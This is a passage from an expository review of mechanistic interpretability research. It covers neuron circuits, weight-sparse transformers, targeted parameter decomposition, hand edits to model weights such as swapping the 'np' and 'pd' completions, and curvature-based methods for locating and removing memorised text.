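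The case for neurons rests partly on the verb-agreement experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. It used pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The faithfulness of a set of neurons $C$ is

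$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the result with all other neurons at their average values, $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron at its average, and $m(M)$ is the result for the intact model. A good set has a faithfulness near 1, while the neurons outside it have a score near 0 on their own.

The results depended on how the neurons were chosen. Integrated gradients, a standard method, estimates a neuron's influence by moving its activation gradually between its values on the two sentences and averaging the gradients along the way. Neurons chosen this way still did slightly worse than the features of sparse autoencoders. A newer method called RelP makes a linear approximation of the model on one input by treating attention weights and some other nonlinear parts as constants. Neurons chosen with RelP did as well as the features, and the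 method needs one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues used the approximation only to choose neurons and ran all the tests on the original model.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The procedure found 257 influential neurons for this question, and they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups. One group related to Texas, another to naming a capital, and another to saying "Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

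This shows that some neurons have clear and predictable effects even in a model with eight billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. It explains the whole answer less convincingly, because the 23 neurons selected were those with the most meaningful descriptions. A circuit for the verb-agreement task also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need good ways to group them.

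### Training networks with few connections

One could also train a network so that its neurons have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

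Gao and colleagues measured the effect with 20 tasks they designed, in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They trained on-off masks to find the smallest circuit that could do each task, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. They counted the nonzero weights in each circuit as its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

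One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
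3. The same head uses the second signal as a value, which brings the type of mark to the last token and determines the answer.

The two neurons and the channels of the attention head have 41 connections in total, so most of these connections are not used in this task. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, parts of the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The model has to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. It estimates the depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one too many. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar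 ability, which is some evidence that they use a similar method. Predicting new errors is a harder test than reproducing the behaviour used to find the circuit, so these results make the explanation considerably more convincing.

### How many single weights make sense

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what these models do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a clear role across all the text a model normally processes. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs meant to identify such tokens.

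A good program should identify all the places where the weight matters and no others. To score a program $f$, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only at the tokens that $f$ picked out:

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\text{CE}_f-\text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_{\varnothing}-\text{CE}_0}.$$

Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the original cross-entropy, $\text{CE}_{\varnothing}$ is the value without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the value after restoring the weight at the chosen tokens. In a second test, they restored the weight at all the other tokens instead. A program passed if it picked out no more than half of all tokens and restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of the loss in the first test and at most 25% in the second.

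One weight in the sparse code model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the cross-entropy by 0.00042. Restoring it at those two words reversed the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

The table shows how many nonzero weights passed on one new text sample, and how many passed reliably across ten. It covers the code model, the dense model Pythia-70M, and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, from Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026).

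| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the relative difference is larger under the stricter test, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed that test. Some of these weights may have roles that the programs couldn't express, because the programs looked only at nearby tokens and couldn't recognise, for example, a reference to a person. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but didn't change the models' ranking. A passing program explains when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases.

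Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that studying the weights as trained avoids the question of whether a learned decomposition reflects the model or the objective used to find it. This is a significant advantage because VPD's results differ between seeds. But this approach applies only to networks trained to be sparse, and Gao and colleagues estimate that these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

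They have also tried to explain existing dense networks with sparse ones. They train a sparse model alongside learned maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of the dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and bridges have some of the same difficulties as learned dictionaries. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose hidden layer is the sparse model's activations, so an explanation of the dense model again depends on how accurately a learned substitute represents it.

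## Decomposing for chosen inputs, and editing the weights

Decomposing a whole language model takes a lot of computation. Even for the very small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, VPD's importance network took more computation to train than the model itself. Someone who wants to understand or change one behaviour might avoid most of this computation by decomposing the model only for inputs that involve that behaviour.

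### Two facts about athletes

Christensen and Smith tried SPD on GPT-2 Small as well as on their toy induction model. For GPT-2, they used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 correctly predicts the last word of both.

With so little data, a decomposition can rely on a shortcut. A few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write "golf" straight into the residual stream, and almost everything earlier would then count as unimportant. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this, with the last layer keeping more subcomponents than it should, which let the other layers keep very few. They added losses that replace only a random selection of layers with masked versions and leave the rest of the original model in place. A shortcut in the last layer is then not always present, and it may clash with the intact layers.

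The finished decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were specific to one of the sentences. One responded to "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods". To suppress a fact, Christensen and Smith took the subcomponent's read and write directions, scaled them to length one, and removed that connection from the original matrix:

$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top.$$

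The number in brackets measures how strongly the whole matrix turns an input along $\hat v$ into an output along $\hat u$. After the edit, an input along $\hat v$ produces no output along $\hat u$.

Suppressing these directions made the correct sport much less likely and had far less effect on the other sentence. It also did little damage on 100 other simple facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it covered both his first and last names. Christensen and Smith think this is because "Kobe" suggests basketball by itself, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

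They conclude that the link between athlete and sport may arise as early as the first MLP layer, whereas earlier work had pointed to the middle of the network. When they deleted the whole MLP layer where an edit works best, GPT-2 could still complete the Bryant sentence, so the fact can't depend on that layer. They can't test the first layer this way because deleting it destroys the model. That layer might only combine the parts of a name into a form that later layers use to retrieve the sport, in which case suppressing its directions would also lose the sport. Asking the edited model other questions about Woods would help to distinguish these explanations.

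### What two sentences leave open

A subcomponent's effect depends on the dot product $v\cdot x$, and the target inputs constrain $v$ only along the directions they span. Suppose every target activation is a multiple of $(1,0)$. The read directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ then give identical readings on all the target data, so any loss computed on that data is the same for both. But on the input $(0,1)$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. Removing the subcomponent that reads along $(1,5)$ would therefore change the model's behaviour on text unrelated to the target.

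Requiring the subcomponents to sum to the original matrix doesn't solve the problem, because another subcomponent can write along the same direction and read $(0,-5)$, which cancels the excess. This other subcomponent has no effect on the target inputs, so it counts as unimportant on them.

Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrate this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They ran SPD on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, using only one of the features as input. The decomposition found the right weights for that feature and arbitrary weights for the other four.

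### Two streams of data

Their solution, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on the target data and on ordinary text at the same time. It keeps VPD's catch-all component $\Delta$, so the masked version of a matrix is

$$W'=\sum_cm_cu_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta.$$

VPD tries to keep $\Delta$ small. Here it can be as large as necessary, because it holds everything the model does only on other text. The two streams treat it differently:

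| | Target data | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on $\Delta$ | Most damaging value from 0 to 1 | Always 1 |
| Masks on subcomponents | Most damaging values allowed by their importance | Random values allowed by their importance |
| Penalty on importance | Yes | Yes, doubled |

On target data, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without relying on $\Delta$. On other text, $\Delta$ is always present without penalty, so a mechanism used only on other text will move into $\Delta$.

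The second stream also determines the choice between the two read directions in the example. If all the masks are 1, the matrix is the original. Lowering a subcomponent's mask to $m$ changes the matrix's output by $(1-m)\,u\,(v\cdot x)$. For the input $(0,1)$, this change is zero with $v=(1,0)$ and $5(1-m)u$ with $v=(1,5)$. The subcomponent with $v=(1,5)$ would usually have to count as important on text that doesn't involve the target mechanism, and the penalty discourages that.

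Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested the method on the compressed-computation network, using three of its 100 inputs as the target. The method recovered the three matching subcomponents of the input matrix, which stayed inactive on the other inputs. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500. Five available subcomponents per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for a full decomposition.

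With a narrow target, the new method can still find only part of a mechanism. In the toy network with an identity matrix, a full decomposition finds two pieces that together copy the whole plane. With one feature as the target, the new method found a single piece that copies only that feature's direction. With two more features added to the target, it recovered the whole matrix.

### Two lines of Python

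There is no known correct decomposition of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether different runs agreed. They used the 67-million-parameter model from the VPD work and the smallest useful target, the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model correctly completes these with "np" and "pd", the usual Python abbreviations.

Two runs with different seeds found largely the same subcomponents, and they agreed more closely than the full VPD decompositions of this model had. The read directions matched especially well. The write directions in the query and key matrices matched less well, which Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute partly to drift. The write directions of both matrices can shift and still align with each other, although the worst-case masks are meant to prevent this.

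They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs: 18 in only the numpy run, 19 in only the pandas run, and 32 in both.

This consistency is encouraging, but the problem was much easier than a full decomposition. Each weight matrix receives only five different vectors, because the two prompts have three tokens each and share the first. Five rank-one pieces can always reproduce what a matrix does to five vectors, so 120 pieces would be enough for the model's 24 matrices.

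The full decomposition activates 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Most of the difference probably comes from merging subcomponents. Suppose two subcomponents matter at only one target token, where their readings are $a$ and $b$. Together they write $au_1+bu_2$, and a single rank-one piece can write the same vector. The target data then provides no reason to keep them separate, even if they have different functions on other inputs. The pieces therefore depend on the target data as well as the model, and Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest.

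### The parts that handle CSS

A broader target avoids some of this merging. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, after removing comments so that the target contained little ordinary English. They estimate that this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. It produced 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of which were needed for an average token, while the full decomposition produced 9,972.

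They then ran the model with only these subcomponents. On CSS, the reduced model's predictions had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original's, a fairly rough match. If the original model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.6 would mean the reduced model gave that token a probability of 55%. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2. The reduced model kept predicting "the" in English text and "count" in Python.

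Removing the ability to write CSS from the full model is harder, since many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey made a shortlist of subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict the hyphen in the middle of a CSS keyword, and another predicts units such as "px" after a number. A third responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing any one of the three made the model's predictions worse on CSS and barely changed them on the other languages. This is good evidence that the three are specific to CSS, but it doesn't show that the whole ability could be removed with so little effect on other languages.

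### Erasing and swapping completions

The most direct test of the method was on a larger model that nobody had fully decomposed, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embedding. For the numpy and pandas prompts, the targeted method found 248 subcomponents. Removing some affected only one prompt, while removing others affected both, including some that the model also uses at the start of every line of text.

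Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed its completion. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked for side effects by running the edited models on more than 100,000 tokens of general text that didn't contain the two prompts, and the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01. They also decomposed the model without using the second data stream or $\Delta$. The resulting subcomponents reproduced the two completions just as correctly, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's output on other text.

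That last result seems to conflict with the clean edits in GPT-2, since Christensen and Smith also trained only on their target sentences. But they removed the directions in a different way and tested for side effects on short factual sentences, which vary much less than general text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried to exchange the two completions. A subcomponent for numpy reads along $v_n$ and writes along $u_n$, and one for pandas reads along $v_p$ and writes along $u_p$. Let $a_n$ and $a_p$ be their readings on their own prompts. The edit keeps the read directions and exchanges the write directions, with a correction for size:

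$$u_nv_n^\top+u_pv_p^\top\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{a_p}{a_n}\,u_pv_n^\top+\frac{a_n}{a_p}\,u_nv_p^\top.$$

On the numpy prompt, the first term now writes $a_pu_p$, exactly what the pandas subcomponent used to write on the pandas prompt.

They chose two pairs in advance, one in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP output matrix, and tried no others. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside longer pieces of code. On most tokens of general text, the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1, including in places where the original predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

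The swap is more impressive than the erasure. Training already favours subcomponents that can be removed without side effects, because it penalises importance in ordinary text, but none of the losses favours subcomponents whose outputs can be swapped. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy case and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

### Editing emoticons by hand

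With a full decomposition, researchers can make similar edits without choosing a target in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues used theirs to make the 67-million-parameter model finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit can't change what follows every colon, because most colons don't start emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that were active almost only on the first character of an emoticon. They edited just one, which had the automatically generated label "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". They kept its read direction $v$ and replaced its write direction $u$ with one based on $u_o$, the direction in the unembedding matrix that raises the score of the token "o":

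$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)v^\top.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's reading $v\cdot x$ is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the edit push towards "o".

For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small matrices added to the same weight matrix while the original weights stay fixed. Training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" in emoticons and penalised changes to the 20 tokens on either side. Bushnaq and colleagues then compared how much each method disturbed the model at a given probability of "o":

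| Adapter trained on | Changes to nearby tokens | Changes to text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit | Larger than the hand edit |
| 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit | Smaller than the hand edit |

Ordinary training therefore did better when it had enough data. The hand edit needed no examples, but only because the decomposition had already been computed. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since the researchers took their training examples from places where the chosen subcomponent was important. Finding examples this way could be an advantage for behaviours that are hard to search for, although emoticons are easy to find with a text search. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise see most promise where labelled data is scarce or people want to understand the edit.

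They describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. They also say this was the first editing technique they tried. The technique ignores layer 3, which lies between the edit and the output and may cause some of the side effects. One possible improvement is to train an adapter whose read or write directions are restricted to those of particular subcomponents.

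### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit does not necessarily show where a behaviour comes from, as earlier work on facts suggests. ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP layer. Researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the activations of a few layers and measures how far the answer recovers.

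If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could reproduce correctly. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

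ROME succeeds so reliably in most layers that there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer left more of the variation in editing success unexplained, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that has built up in several others. Tracing may still correctly show which activations carry a fact, even if it doesn't show which weights are best to edit.

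Wang and Veitch (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which examines attempts to make a language model more truthful. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones using those heads' outputs. Adding a fixed vector to those outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit to randomly chosen heads worked much less well. This looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads have a special role in truthfulness.

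But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to an edit that could use all the heads. Editing just one head worked as well as editing the whole model for five of 24 heads chosen at random, and the classifiers had not done well on any of those five. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit on its own is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

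Much the same objection applies to the emoticon edit, which replaced the subcomponent's original write direction with one from the unembedding matrix. The edit's success shows that the subcomponent can detect the start of an emoticon, but it doesn't show how the model normally chooses the next character. A neuron or a trained classifier that detected the same thing might have worked equally well.

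The swap of "np" and "pd" is better evidence. Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't train the edit, so it left much less room for creating a new mechanism than Wang and Veitch's edits did. It also used both directions of each subcomponent, and would probably have failed if either had been wrong. However, the two pairs contain only four of the 248 subcomponents. The swap supports a description of what those four read and write, but is much weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit. Repeating it with many other pairs, and with neurons or singular directions, would show how unusual the result is.

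A small set of subcomponents can reproduce a prediction without explaining it. Bushnaq and colleagues' model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Running the model with only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. Four of them carried the information that the princess is female to the next word, and two responded to the verb and made a pronoun more likely. But when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they selected subcomponents that could withstand such masks, they needed 150, and a search for damaging masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six are enough when the other subcomponents are removed, but the full model also has to suppress other words it might have predicted.

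### Duplicate mechanisms

Minimality can also leave out one of two redundant mechanisms, which is a particular problem when erasing knowledge. In targeted decomposition, the omitted mechanism ends up in $\Delta$, so editing the subcomponents won't change it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden duplicates by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the circuit of active subcomponents running alone. A duplicate in $\Delta$ should make the removal nearly harmless in the full model but damaging in the circuit. They found some such cases in the CSS decomposition and none in the decomposition for numpy and pandas. The test is coarse because it works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely, which limits it to a small fraction of the subcomponents. In the numpy case, removals often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, which makes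 the two hard to compare.

For numpy and pandas, the successful erasure is stronger evidence than this test. The $\Delta$ components were still in place when Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents, so a working duplicate should have restored the completion. But this evidence covers only the prompts they tested, and a model may store the same fact separately for other sentences. After Christensen and Smith suppressed the link from Tiger Woods to golf, GPT-2 still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

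## Finding parameter directions from loss gradients and curvature

Ablation tests what a network does when a piece of it is missing or much smaller. Another method is to change the weights very slightly. If a small step along a direction in parameter space changes the output on some input, that direction matters for that input. This method doesn't require choosing masks, but its results only hold for small steps.

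### Steep and flat directions

Take a network with two weights and the output $w_1w_2x$. It has learned to copy its input, with both weights equal to 1. For the input $x=1$, half the squared error is

$$L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

A gradient lists how fast a number changes as each weight changes. The gradient of the output is $(1,1)$ here, because raising either weight slightly raises the output by the same amount. The gradient of the loss is $(0,0)$, because the error is already as low as it can be. To find out which steps would do damage, one needs the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope itself changes. The Hessian is the matrix of all of them:

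$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\quad\text{after a small step }\delta.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 2, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0. The eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss, so one direction is steep and the other flat:

| Step | New weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1,\,0.1)$ | $(1.1,\,1.1)$ | 1.21 | 0.022 |
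| $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ | $(1.1,\,0.9)$ | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

Both steps change each weight by the same amount, but one increases the loss about 440 times as much as the other. Studying the weights one at a time wouldn't reveal this difference, because the loss has a curvature of 1 along each of them.

The flat direction exists because raising one weight while lowering the other can leave their product almost unchanged. Attention heads have the same freedom in their value and output matrices. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that this kind of freedom obscures a network's computation, and that networks that generalise well probably have more of it than their architecture alone implies.

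### Estimating curvature in a large network

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes about $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries for GPT-2 Small. A common substitute, the Fisher information matrix, needs only first derivatives:

$$F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, over many inputs $x$, with each token $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. For a direction $d$, $d^\top Fd$ is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change along $d$. A small step $\varepsilon d$ changes the predictions by an average KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2d^\top Fd$.

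This matrix is as large as the Hessian, so researchers approximate it again with K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately. Suppose a matrix receives the activation $a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to the matrix itself is then $ga^\top$. For a rank-one direction $uv^\top$, K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

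$$\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big].$$

The Kronecker-factored approximation to the Fisher matrix requires only the matrices $G=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ and $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, $G$ and $A$ together contain 1.2 million numbers, compared with 348 billion in the exact Fisher matrix. Pairing an eigenvector of $G$ with an eigenvector of $A$ gives a rank-one direction whose estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues.

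*Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent, which isn't true in practice. The error can be large for a mechanism that is active on few inputs. Suppose $u\cdot g$ and $v\cdot a$ are both 1 on the same 1% of inputs and 0 on all others. The true average curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.0001.

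### Explaining the gradient on each input

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that looks for a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, such that for any one input, a few of them can reconstruct the gradient. L3D avoids averaging over inputs.

The gradient has to be of something that isn't already at its minimum. The divergence between an output and itself has a gradient of zero, like the loss in the two-weight example. L3D therefore measures how far an output is from the output on another, randomly chosen input. Training then repeats four steps:

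1. Pair each input $x_i$ in a batch with a random input $x_r$, and compute the gradient $h_i=\nabla_WD\big(f(x_i,W),f(x_r)\big)$ at the original weights.
2. Multiply $h_i$ by a learned matrix $V^{\text{in}}$, which gives one number for each direction.
3. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by another learned matrix, $V^{\text{out}}$, whose columns are the directions, and adjust both matrices to reduce the relative error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ of the reconstruction $\hat h$.

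L3D is close to training a sparse autoencoder on gradients instead of activations. To save memory, it stores each direction in a low-rank form called a Tucker decomposition. For a weight matrix, this is $PKQ^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ have few columns and $K$ is a small square matrix. A direction can have a rank above one and cover several weight matrices.

Christensen and Smith point out that L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas APD and SPD reconstruct the weights. L3D's directions therefore don't have to sum to the network's weights, and they have no natural size or sign. Removing a direction isn't well defined, so Chrisman and colleagues instead move the weights along it by an amount they choose.

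On the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. In a harder test, a network with five hidden neurons computed ten weighted sums of its ten inputs, so many weights took part in several computations. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The sums' coefficients, calculated from those directions, matched the true ones with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

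Another network received 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were active or inactive together. L3D had eight directions available, learned one for each group and left two unused. Chrisman and colleagues expected each group to need a rank-five direction, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't establish how complex a mechanism is.

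Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a language model with about eight million parameters, trained on children's stories. Of the 100 directions, one mainly affected the prediction of the word after "Thank", changing the score of "you" the most. Another affected the name predicted after "Lily and". They judged most of the directions interpretable but didn't measure this systematically. The reconstruction error was 40%. An image model had a lower error of 23%, but its directions seemed harder to interpret, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to interpretability.

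### Small steps and full removal

In the superposition model, pushing the weights far enough along one direction switched off the corresponding feature. Chrisman and colleagues ran the same test on a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the corresponding output. Large steps began to change the other outputs too, but much less.

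These results are encouraging, but a local slope can give a badly wrong estimate of a large change's effect. In the two-weight network, $(1,-1)$ is a flat direction, but a step ten times as long as the one in the table sets the weights to $(2,0)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Similarly, a ReLU neuron with an input of −0.1 has zero gradient, but raising the input by more than 0.1 would switch it on. APD's gradient attributions had the same weakness with large attention scores.

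Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that L3D depends on the "somewhat surprising" success of local approximations, and they aren't sure that this success extends to all circuits. They hope that using random reference outputs averages out some of the problem, but this can't help with the switched-off neuron, whose gradient is zero whatever the reference.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) tested larger steps in a model with four billion parameters. Rosser fine-tuned low-rank adapters on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, then computed the gradient of the training loss for each pair. After rescaling the gradients so that steep directions wouldn't dominate, Rosser learned 500 directions, called atoms, so that each gradient could be reconstructed by combining a few of them.

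Moving the adapter weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to 0%. A change along another atom reduced the share of answers in which the model asked for missing input from 50% to 0%. Both atoms came from the training gradients, without anyone specifying the behaviours in advance.

However, most of the atoms were poor. Rosser scored each one by the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its 20 most relevant documents, and only 43 of the 500 scored above 0.1. The atom for bulleted lists scored 0.103, so this measure didn't predict which atoms could steer the model. The suppression results are less convincing than the increase in bulleted lists, because a large enough disturbance can make any format disappear. For example, the model became incoherent at large step sizes with the atom for yes-or-no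 answers.

### What the flat directions hold

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to split the weights themselves. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and calculated $G$ and $A$ for its MLP matrices. With $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the eigenvectors and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ for their eigenvalues, each matrix is exactly

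$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j.$$

The estimated curvature of piece $(i,j)$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by curvature, kept enough of the top ones to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on memorised historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of passages recited exactly.

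| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

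In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It lost more accuracy on rare kinds of facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed by a few points at most.

The edit also raised the cross-entropy on ordinary text by about 0.18, so some general damage is likely. But that doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to remove by training on examples of the text to be forgotten. BalancedSubnet damaged ordinary text prediction slightly more, yet GSM8K accuracy fell only to 61.0%. It was much worse than the edit at suppressing quotations it hadn't trained on, and the model still recited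 60% of them.

It is less clear from the results whether K-FAC is the best way to choose the directions. Deleting small singular values from the MLP matrices of one layer reduced recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, and damaged ordinary text slightly less than the K-FAC edit did. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the singular value edit. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels. Calculating the directions required no memorised examples, but Merullo and colleagues needed them to choose which layers to edit.

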